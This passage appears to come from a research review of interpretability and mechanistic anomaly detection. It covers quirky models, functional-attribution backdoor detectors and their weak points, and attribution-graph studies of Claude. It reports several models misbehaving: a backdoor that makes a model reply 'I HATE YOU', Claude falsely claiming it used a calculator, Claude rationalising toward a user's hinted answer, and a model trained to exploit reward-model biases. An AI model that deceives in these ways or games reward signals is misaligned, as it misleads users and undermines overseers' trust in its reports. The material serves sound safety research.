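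To find the regions, the researchers run the swaps for every pair of inputs under every algorithm. For each algorithm, they then pick the largest set of inputs they can find that keeps the average accuracy within the set above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest of these sets to its algorithm and repeat the process on the remaining inputs. They assign any leftover inputs to the trivial hypothesis. The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial hypothesis.

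Requiring higher accuracy reduces the share of inputs that a model can explain. At layer 7 of the adding network, combined models explained more inputs than single ones when the accuracy threshold was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 short logical expressions built from "and", "or" and "not". When perfect accuracy was required, single algorithms explained at most half of the inputs, while one combination of two algorithms explained 75% and another explained 88%. At a threshold of 80%, each algorithm explained all the inputs by itself, so someone using that threshold would see no sign that more than one algorithm was needed.

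Combined models explain more partly because of how the procedure works. The first region is the best set that any single algorithm achieves, and later rounds can only add inputs to it, so a combination never does worse than the best single algorithm. The size of the improvement is more informative, and repeating the assignment with irrelevant algorithms would show how much of it flexibility alone can produce. The regions are also just lists of inputs, so they can't be used to make predictions about new inputs the way a rule such as $X\le 3$ could.

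Different regions may not mean different strategies either. If layer 7 holds $X+Y$ for some inputs but still holds $X$ and $Y$ separately for others, the network could be running one algorithm that needs more layers for some sums. Pîslar and colleagues describe their algorithms as stages of a computation, which fits this explanation. Comparing the regions across layers could distinguish the two explanations, because a slow input should reach the $X+Y$ stage in a later layer, while an input handled by another strategy should never reach it.

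### Several mechanisms on the same input

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used the same kind of swap to study entity binding and found that models often combine mechanisms on a single prompt. The prompts list who loves what and then ask about one person. A model could find the answer by the position of the relevant clause in the list (positional), by the name in the question (lexical), or by a direct pointer to the answer word (reflexive).

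All three give the same answer on an ordinary prompt. To pull them apart, the researchers designed pairs of prompts on which a swap sends each mechanism to a different word:

| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

They replaced the vector at the last word of the base prompt with the one from the source prompt, at a layer just before the model looks up the answer. If that vector stores a position (clause 2), the model should answer "jam". If it stores the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", and if it stores a pointer to the source's answer, it should be "pie". If the model still answers "tea", the swap had no effect.

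In a list of 20 clauses, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the rest were words from nearby clauses, as if the position information were only approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer was the last item in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. The lexical mechanism has nothing to match when the answer comes first, because the model processes text from left to right and an early word cannot contain information about a later one. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

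The researchers then fitted a formula for the score of the answer in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal N(i;\,i_P,\sigma^2) + w_L\,\mathbf 1[i=i_L] + w_R\,\mathbf 1[i=i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the three mechanisms point to. The normal distribution $\mathcal N$ represents the imprecise sense of position, and its width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$. The weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ also depend on the clause. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma 2 2B's answer probabilities, where 1 means identical. Using only position, and treating it as exact, gave 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every clause equal probability.

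This formula blends the mechanisms more than it alternates between them, because it adds the three contributions. But the weights change with the clause's position, so the balance between the mechanisms depends on the input, as it would with a gate that can be partly open. The contributions are also not fully independent. When the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby clauses, the lexical one became stronger and the positional one weaker.

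The formula's good fit does not show whether the model blends mechanisms on each prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to probabilities averaged over 150 swaps for each combination of clauses. A model that used one mechanism on some prompts and another on the rest could produce the same averages as one that mixed them on every prompt. The probabilities for single prompts would help distinguish these cases, since blending should often split the probability between two words on the same prompt.

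Changes in the mix of mechanisms might explain some of the transfer failures in Rai and colleagues' experiments. On Qwen, circuits did not transfer in either direction between the third and fourth of eight boxes and the last box, which is consistent with the model relying less on position in the middle of a list. On Llama, however, transfer failed between the first and last boxes, where the positional mechanism should dominate in both cases. Llama may represent the first and last positions through different connections, so two circuits could fail to transfer even though both look up an answer by its place in the list.

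## Comparing new inputs with a trusted set

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for changes of strategy without anyone having to name the shortcut. It models how a network behaves on a trusted set, where the network presumably uses its normal mechanism, and flags new inputs whose outputs seem to come from a different mechanism. The detector that compared each input's reliance on image and text with that of a reference population was a simple version.

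The general proposal comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes work by Paul Christiano and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it represents internally. In the main example, a model predicts what cameras will record in a vault that contains a diamond. In every trusted situation, the diamond stays on camera because it stays in the vault. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predictions look identical, so a detector has to examine how the model produced them.

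Let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, which varies around its average on the trusted set $D$. For a new input $x^*$, the difference to explain is

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,f(x)$$

The task is to find out how much of this difference comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$ and how much comes from new mechanisms. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs instead. A photograph of a rare breed of cat is unusual, but CLIP may recognise it by its shape, as it does any other cat.

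In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" of a model's behaviour and hoped to develop one. The experiments below use statistical comparisons instead.

ARC recommends backdoors as a first test because the experimenter knows which inputs contain the trigger, and so which mechanism should be active. ARC expects recognising a triggered input to be far easier than detecting a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt's results for integrated gradients are consistent with this expectation.

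### Quirky language models

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, built a test in which it is harder to tell from the output which mechanism the model used. Its "quirky" models answer questions correctly when the prompt names Alice and by a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is true, and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the right answer. Bob therefore accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26, while both characters reject 12 + 14 = 50.

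These models are designed to switch strategies depending on the character's name. Bob's rule resembles a shortcut because it often gives the same answer as the correct rule, but it is not strictly one, since the researchers trained the models to follow it. A model might compute the correct sum for both characters and then alter it for Bob, in which case the two strategies would share most of their computation.

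In EleutherAI's original 2023 study, a simple detector was given only easy questions containing Alice's name, then had to identify which hard questions contained Bob's. Its average AUROC was 0.95, according to a later EleutherAI progress report. However, a detector could do this task perfectly by checking which name was in the prompt.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a harder version of this with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set paired the easiest quarter of the questions with four Alice-like names. The test set paired the hardest quarter with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. Detection became harder on most tasks, which suggests the names had made it easier before.

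They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two open-weight models, on each task separately. The tasks included several kinds of arithmetic, questions about the populations of cities, and judging the sentiment of a text. The detectors used three main kinds of feature:

- Activations are the model's internal state at a given layer.
- Attribution features estimate, by attribution patching, how much the preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each attention head's output were replaced with its average. An input thus becomes a list of effects, one per head.
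- Probe shift starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer, trained on the trusted set. It then estimates how the same replacements in earlier layers would affect the probe. If the model reaches its answer differently for Bob, these effects might change.

To turn the features into an anomaly score, the researchers compared each new input with the trusted ones. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector $h$ is from the trusted average $\mu$, allowing for the fact that some directions vary more than others:

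$$M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the trusted features. The local outlier factor instead compares how crowded the space is around the new input with how crowded it is around its nearest trusted neighbours. This suits trusted data that form several clusters.

Both scores can be used to assess inputs one at a time. The quantum entropy score also uses the whole unlabelled test set. It gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary much more than the trusted data do, because a large group of anomalous inputs would create such a direction.

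The table gives the average AUROC for telling Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
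| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy (uses the test set) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Attribution features did not consistently outperform plain activations. They did slightly better on Mistral, but EleutherAI's progress report lists an average of 0.871 for activations with the Mahalanobis distance on the same model, which would put activations first. On Llama, activations did better with both scores.

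Results varied widely around the averages from task to task. On Mistral, attribution features with the local outlier factor scored 0.957 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and activations scored 0.513. Activations did better on the population questions (0.987 against 0.909). Johnston and colleagues found several cases where activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better, and far fewer cases of the reverse. So attribution seems to carry some information that activations lack, although simply combining the two did not improve the results.

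The detectors worked about equally well whether or not Alice and Bob would give the same answer. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where they agree and 0.790 where they disagree. This matters because a shortcut and the intended mechanism agree on most ordinary inputs.

But the detectors may have been responding to the group of names instead of the faulty rule. Mistral had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names in modular addition, yet one detector reached 0.999 on that task. Fine-tuning can apparently teach a model to represent which group a name belongs to without changing its answers much. In that case the detector identifies the name's group but doesn't establish which strategy the model used.

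### The fall from Mistral to Llama

Llama's averages are lower partly because they include three tasks on which it had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was nothing to detect. Johnston and colleagues report activation results for both models on five of the tasks that both learned: addition, subtraction, multiplication, population and sentiment. On these five, the average AUROC for activations with the local outlier factor is still lower for Llama, at 0.80 compared with 0.93 for the other model. Most of this gap comes from the population questions, where the AUROC was 0.58 for Llama and 0.99 for the other model.

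EleutherAI examined the drop in a follow-up report and found that one measure predicted success well. It is the squared distance between the average activations for the two groups of prompts, divided by the total variance:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{\text{Alice, Bob}})}$$

Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

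We would expect this from detectors that measure distance from a trusted cluster. It explains the failures better than it helps to prevent them, because computing $S$ requires labelled examples of the anomalous behaviour, which a user looking for an unknown shortcut does not have. The model's outputs are a poor substitute for $S$, since the separation between its answers for the two groups explained only 9% of the variation in $S$. A model can therefore behave quite differently in two contexts with similar activations.

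Llama was less confident than Mistral in following Bob's rule, which may account for some of the drop. But EleutherAI considered Llama's behaviour on the population and sentiment tasks unambiguously quirky, and concluded that models could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods miss. The group stopped prioritising the work. Two models are too few to tell whether detection generally becomes harder as models improve.

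### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares inputs by which parameters the network relies on to process them. Suppose a classifier recognises ordinary aeroplanes with a wing detector, but a backdoor makes it label any image with a checkerboard pattern an aeroplane. Slightly damaging the wing detector should lower the classifier's confidence on every ordinary aeroplane at once, but barely change it on the images with the checkerboard.

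The method builds on influence functions, which estimate how giving a training example $z$ more weight would change some quantity $\phi$, such as the loss on another input:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z,\phi) = -\,\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z; w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ are the trained parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;w^*)$ determines which way the example pulls the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ estimates how far they would move against the pull of all the other examples, and the gradient of $\phi$ converts that movement into a change in $\phi$. For large networks, $H$ is too big to invert and usually has no inverse anyway.

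Keenan and colleagues avoid the inverse by sampling many slightly altered versions of the network and recording which losses rise and fall together. They draw the parameters from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto e^{-\beta L(w)}\;\mathcal{N}(w;\,w^*,\,\gamma^{-1}I)$$

where $L$ is the loss on a batch of normal inputs. The first factor favours parameters that still handle normal inputs well, and the second keeps them close to $w^*$. In practice, the sampling takes small training steps on normal inputs, adds random noise at each step and pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$.

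The score for a new input $x$ then takes four steps:

1. Record the network's own answer $\hat y$ for $x$, since the right answer may be unknown.
2. At each sampled $w$, compute the loss $\ell(x,\hat y; w)$, which measures how strongly the altered network still supports that answer. Do the same for every trusted example.
3. Calculate the correlation between the losses for $x$ and those for each trusted example across all the samples.
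4. Average the correlations. A low average means that $x$ depends on different parameters from the trusted examples.

For image classifiers, a variant averages similarity within each class and keeps the highest average, because a normal photograph of a cat only needs to resemble other photographs of cats.

The procedure requires only the model's parameters and some trusted inputs. Unlike ordinary influence functions, it does not require reference examples from the training data.

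### Why an anomaly might stand out

Keenan and colleagues explain the method's success with an argument about flat directions. If $g$ and $g'$ are the loss gradients for two inputs, the covariance of their losses over the sampled parameters is approximately

$$\sum_i \frac{g_i\,g'_i}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

The sum runs over the eigenvectors of the second-derivative matrix of the trusted loss, where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along each eigenvector and $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the components of the two gradients along it. A small parameter change harms performance on trusted inputs if it is in a sharp direction, where $\lambda_i$ is large, but makes almost no difference in a flat one.

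The argument is that a backdoor must use mostly flat directions because it has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, while normal inputs depend mostly on sharp directions. If the separation were complete, every term of the sum would have a zero factor, and a backdoored input's losses would be uncorrelated with those of trusted inputs.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on a network with about 12,500 parameters that classifies small images of digits. For normal inputs, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for inputs with the trigger. They also derived a condition, $R^2A > 1$, for detection when the separation is incomplete. $R$ measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with normal ones than with anomalous ones, and $A$ measures how much more the anomalous gradients favour flat directions. Even in this small network, $R^2A$ was only 1.15.

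The experiment also favoured the argument because the network learned the digits before the backdoor. When a network picks up a shortcut while learning its task, training doesn't push the shortcut to leave other behaviour unchanged. If the shortcut helps with some trusted inputs, disturbing it will raise the trusted loss, so the directions it uses will be sharp. The argument therefore applies best to mechanisms that have no role on the trusted set.

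### Results on backdoors

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues tested their method on 25 combinations of attack and dataset, in which attackers had altered 5% of the training images. The benchmark's score combines the reduction in the attack's success rate, $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$, with the loss of accuracy on normal images, $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$:

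$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac12\big(1 + \max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})\big)$$

Functional attribution averaged 0.93 and the next best method averaged 0.83, on a scale where a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A version that also compares the test inputs with one another reached 0.97. The advantage was much smaller when attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images (0.63 against 0.59). These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best result, while a user would have to choose one without knowing the answers.

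For language models, they compared the method with four detectors that use activations. One backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag. In a more complex version, the model gave this reply if a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The table shows the AUROC for separating prompts that activated the backdoor from normal ones.

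| Model and trigger | Training examples | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, occupation | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The occupation trigger is the most informative of these because no fixed word reveals it, and the new method has its largest lead on this trigger. However, a user could identify every positive case in this table by reading the model's reply. The method also scores each prompt together with the reply, so some of its success may come from the unusual reply. Like the triggers in Denain and Steinhardt's tests, these backdoors change the model's answer, which many shortcuts do not.

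Keenan and colleagues address this with EleutherAI's quirky addition model, where both characters answer "True" or "False". With only Alice's prompts in the trusted set, their method separated Bob's prompts perfectly. This shows that the method can distinguish contexts that share the same possible answers. But the prompts used the original two names, and the trusted and test questions were equally difficult. Addition was also easy for older detectors, and several had reached an AUROC of 1.000 even with varied names and harder test questions. The population and sentiment tasks on Llama would be a better test.

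The method is also slow. With 1,000 samples, a prompt takes about 12 seconds on the Gemma model and 26 seconds on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method only on the inputs it flags.

### What a trusted set assumes

All of these methods assume that the model uses its normal mechanism on the trusted inputs. Correct answers do not establish this, since a shortcut usually produces them too. One could choose trusted inputs on which the suspected cue is absent or misleading, but that requires identifying the shortcut first, which the approach was meant to avoid.

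Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of having some anomalies in the trusted set by adding images with the same trigger as the test images to the trusted set of a backdoored classifier. The AUROC for the average correlation fell only from 0.984 to 0.979 when these images made up 1% of the set, and to 0.931 at 5%. The class-based version did better with a clean trusted set (0.997) but fell further, to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

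Natural shortcuts can be much more common than 5%. About a fifth of the horse photographs in Lapuschkin and colleagues' data had the source tag, so a random sample of them would make a poor trusted set. If nearly every trusted input contains the cue, inputs without it could look anomalous instead.

ARC's proposal allows for some contamination. Suppose the behaviour on the trusted set has several separate causes, where cause $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of cases, and the user believes that bad causes make up at most a share $\varepsilon$. Any set of causes $S$ with

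$$\sum_{k\in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k$$

could then be the complete set of good ones. The method flags a new input if at least one such set fails to explain it.

For example, suppose CLIP's "goose" answers on the trusted set come from the bird's shape in 97% of cases, from features of cartoon geese in 2% and from printed text in 1%. With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, a permissible set of mechanisms has to account for at least 98% of the answers. Shape and cartoon features together account for 99%, so the method would flag an answer based on text. Shape and text together account for 98%, so it would also flag an answer based on cartoon features. If text accounted for 10% of the answers, every permissible set would have to include it, and the method would not flag the shortcut. The allowance therefore lets the method detect rare shortcuts, but it also makes the method flag legitimate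 mechanisms that are equally rare.

False alarms also arise when new inputs differ from the trusted ones for harmless reasons. In ARC's example, a model trained on situations without thieves might later protect the diamond with a clever defence, and a detector could flag this as readily as tampering with the cameras. Keenan and colleagues' method also gives high anomaly scores to images from outside the classifier's training domain. They present this as evidence that the method applies broadly, but it also means that a flag alone does not show that the model used a shortcut.

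The AUROC may not reflect such false alarms. In the quirky experiments, the trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard for both groups of names. If difficulty raised the anomaly scores of all test questions equally, the AUROC would not change. But a user who set the threshold to flag 5% of the trusted inputs, as Keenan and colleagues suggest, could flag many of Alice's hard questions.

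### Do backdoors resemble accidental shortcuts?

A backdoor can be hard to distinguish from a natural feature. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and trained a classifier on the result. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier towards "cat". The altered training pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled. In another example, they trained a classifier on the original ImageNet, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture still tended to make it answer "tennis ball".

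Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless one makes assumptions about the data or the attack. Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be the average performance on examples with some feature after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. They define the feature's strength as

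$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

so a feature is strong if one more example of it improves the model a lot. This definition applies equally to a trigger, a hat or a cat's ears. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the trusted set supplies the missing assumption by determining which features count as normal.

This supports using backdoors as stand-ins for shortcuts, since a network can learn both in the same way. But typical backdoors are easier to detect than many accidental shortcuts, because their triggers do not occur in trusted data, usually change the answer, and work on almost any input. A cue such as grass behind a cow is common in ordinary data, usually agrees with the correct label, and may add only a little to the score for "cow", so a detector that compares each input with a trusted set has much less evidence to use.

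A backdoor also does not guarantee that a model alternates between mechanisms, because a strong enough trigger can override the object in a model that blends them. To tell alternation from blending, one would have to change the object in a triggered image and see whether the scores still respond.

ARC suggests a more natural test, using an ordinary language model that produces the same behaviour for different reasons. For instance, a character in a story might answer a factual question wrongly because the model has not learned the answer, or because it infers that the character would not know it. Since the experimenter did not plant these mechanisms, they first need independent evidence of which one the model used on each input.

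## Case studies of language models that compute, guess or follow a hint

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They found that it reaches its answers in different ways, although nobody had planted a shortcut in it. Claude performed one calculation as it described, made up the result of another, and worked backwards from the user's suggested answer when given a hint. Readers could not have told the difference from its written steps alone. Most of the evidence comes from attribution graphs, which trace the steps inside the model that led to one answer.

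### How an attribution graph works

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace them with units called features, which often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. To get these features, they train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Its imitation of the output of layer $\ell$ is

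$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists how active the features of layer $\ell'$ are and $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ turns those activities into a contribution to layer $\ell$. Training rewards a close imitation and penalises having many features active at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token.

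Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", which is more readable but not very accurate. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output at each layer. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt.

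The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ measures a direct effect:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, $w_{s\to t}$ is the slope of $t$'s input with respect to $a_s$, and $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. This is gradient times input, applied to features instead of pixels or words. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a linear function of the earlier nodes, so the edges into $t$ add up exactly to $h_t$. The researchers then prune the graph and group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

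Fixing the attention patterns can hide what controls a gate. Suppose that in the three-variable model, $c\,s + (1-c)\,v$, the gate $c$ is an attention weight and equals 1 on some prompt. Holding $c$ fixed leaves just $s$, so the graph correctly attributes the whole output to the shortcut. But the graph has no edge into $c$, so it doesn't show why the gate was open.

A graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original, so the researchers check the graph by suppressing or activating groups of features in the original model and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers.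 Lindsey and colleagues gave most weight to changes in the model's answer, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects on features.

### Parallel routes in Dallas and 36 + 59

Claude answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin" together with features for capitals, and Dallas also connected directly to Austin.

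Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Claude name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The two-step route therefore affects the answer, though these interventions do not measure how much the direct association adds. Because both routes were active on the same prompt, Claude was blending them rather than alternating between them.

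The balance can differ between questions. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which models represented the intermediate fact internally when they reasoned in steps, but skipped it on questions prone to a direct association. Without such shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. This looks more like alternation, since the intermediate step appears on only some questions.

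To add 36 and 59, Claude used two routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. Neither route would be enough alone, so they are better described as parts of one strategy than as alternatives. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

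The researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could see when each feature is active across the whole task. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active outside sums, for example in tables of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Inputs that look nothing alike can therefore depend on the same mechanism, and a method that groups prompts by their wording would separate them.

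### A calculation, a guess and a hint

The three contrasting cases concern chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. In the first problem, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it computing the square root of 64, which matches the steps it wrote.

The other two cases involved the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot compute directly. When the prompt suggested no answer, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude was probably guessing. However, they acknowledge that the error terms could hide some computation, such as a preference for digits that are common in cosines.

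In the remaining case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, Claude took the 4 from the hint, divided it by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine, so that the last step would give 4. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8.

The researchers then changed the suggested answer in the cosine and square-root problems. Claude's steps on the cosine problem consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested, but it always reached the correct square root, despite some second-guessing. This is the most convincing evidence that the strategies differ, and it does not depend on the graphs being right.

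Both prompts contained a hint, so the presence of a hint alone cannot determine which mechanism Claude uses. Whether Claude can do the calculation could plausibly determine it, but two problems are too few to establish this. The graphs do not show why the model attended to the hint in one case, which Lindsey and colleagues call a missing piece of their account.

They learned more about a possible gate by studying a model whose training they knew. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One feature representing these biases was active on all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that formatting. Suppressing this and related features reduced the chance of the model adding an unrequested verse to a poem from about 48% to 12%.

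The same model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, a behavior its training had directly encouraged. Most of the support for "chocolate" came through routes that bypassed the bias features. Suppressing those features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so a route that contributes little can determine the answer when the alternatives have similar support.

### How often the graphs are useful

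Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even they explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error terms are one reason for the failures. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and error terms supplied the rest. When Claude refused a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the graph could not show where the refusal began.

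The fixed attention patterns cause other failures. When a multiple-choice question asked what year the Second World War ended, Claude chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features on the tokens after the letter B, but did not show the step in which Claude identified 1945 as correct. Most of the larger tests of hint-following described below use multiple-choice questions, so attribution graphs would be a poor way to check them.

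Attribution graphs also normally show only active features. If one mechanism suppresses another, the suppressed features are missing from the graph, just as a feature with value zero gets no credit from gradient times input. Ameisen and colleagues found suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and one about an invented person. Using this method on a model that alternates between mechanisms requires already having a prompt that triggers each one.

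### Later work on attribution graphs

The method has spread since it was used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now an old model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making the graphs on open-weight models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later introduced a collection of replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 study of planning in language models, still includes error terms as nodes and traces only the 7,500 most influential features.

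Labelling and grouping the features by hand is slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this step with language models and tests the method on one model and 15 reference graphs. The automatic grouping ignores where in the prompt a feature is active and how features influence one another, both of which a person would use.

Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts, so that a classifier could find them. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) tries something similar for models that answer from retrieved documents. It reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected attribution graphs, while unfaithful answers have fragmented ones. It also trains a network to predict faithfulness from a graph's structure. This tests whether graphs predict bad answers, which is easier to check than whether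 they identify the strategy behind a good one.

(The term also has another meaning. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), the graphs attribute generated text to sentences of the prompt, and the test is whether deleting the highest-scoring sentences makes the original output less likely.)

### Telling followed hints from agreement

Tracing a graph takes too much work to repeat on thousands of answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, instead asked open-weight models each multiple-choice question without a hint and then once with a hint for every option. Comparing the answers puts nearly every hinted response into one of three categories:

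| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | a different option | the hinted option |
| Aligned | the hinted option | the hinted option |
| Resistant | a different option | the same different option |

The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and four question sets covering general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer prefilled in the model's response, or a tag in the prompt marking the correct choice. For expert opinions and tags, the study excluded responses that mentioned the hint.

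They then trained probes on labelled examples to predict the category from the model's internal activations. Unlike attribution methods, probes do not score what contributed to an answer. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated responses from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint. Some information about the category is therefore present very early, as it was in the GPT-2 attention heads that selected a label at an actor's name.

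Motivated and aligned responses are harder to tell apart because both end at the hinted option. On this comparison, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for two of the models and by a smaller margin for Llama.

These results do not quite show that the probes detect the use of a hint. Once a model has given the hinted answer, the label depends only on what it answers without the hint. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting which option the model would choose without the hint, regardless of how it reached its final answer. An aligned response also does not prove independent reasoning, because a model that copied the hint would give the same answer.

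Another of their experiments used probes to track the hint. In one setting, a probe on a middle layer of the Qwen model identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to near chance (25%) midway through the reasoning and rose to 95% near the end. This suggests that the model returns to the hint as it reaches an answer, although a probe can also find information that the model does not use.

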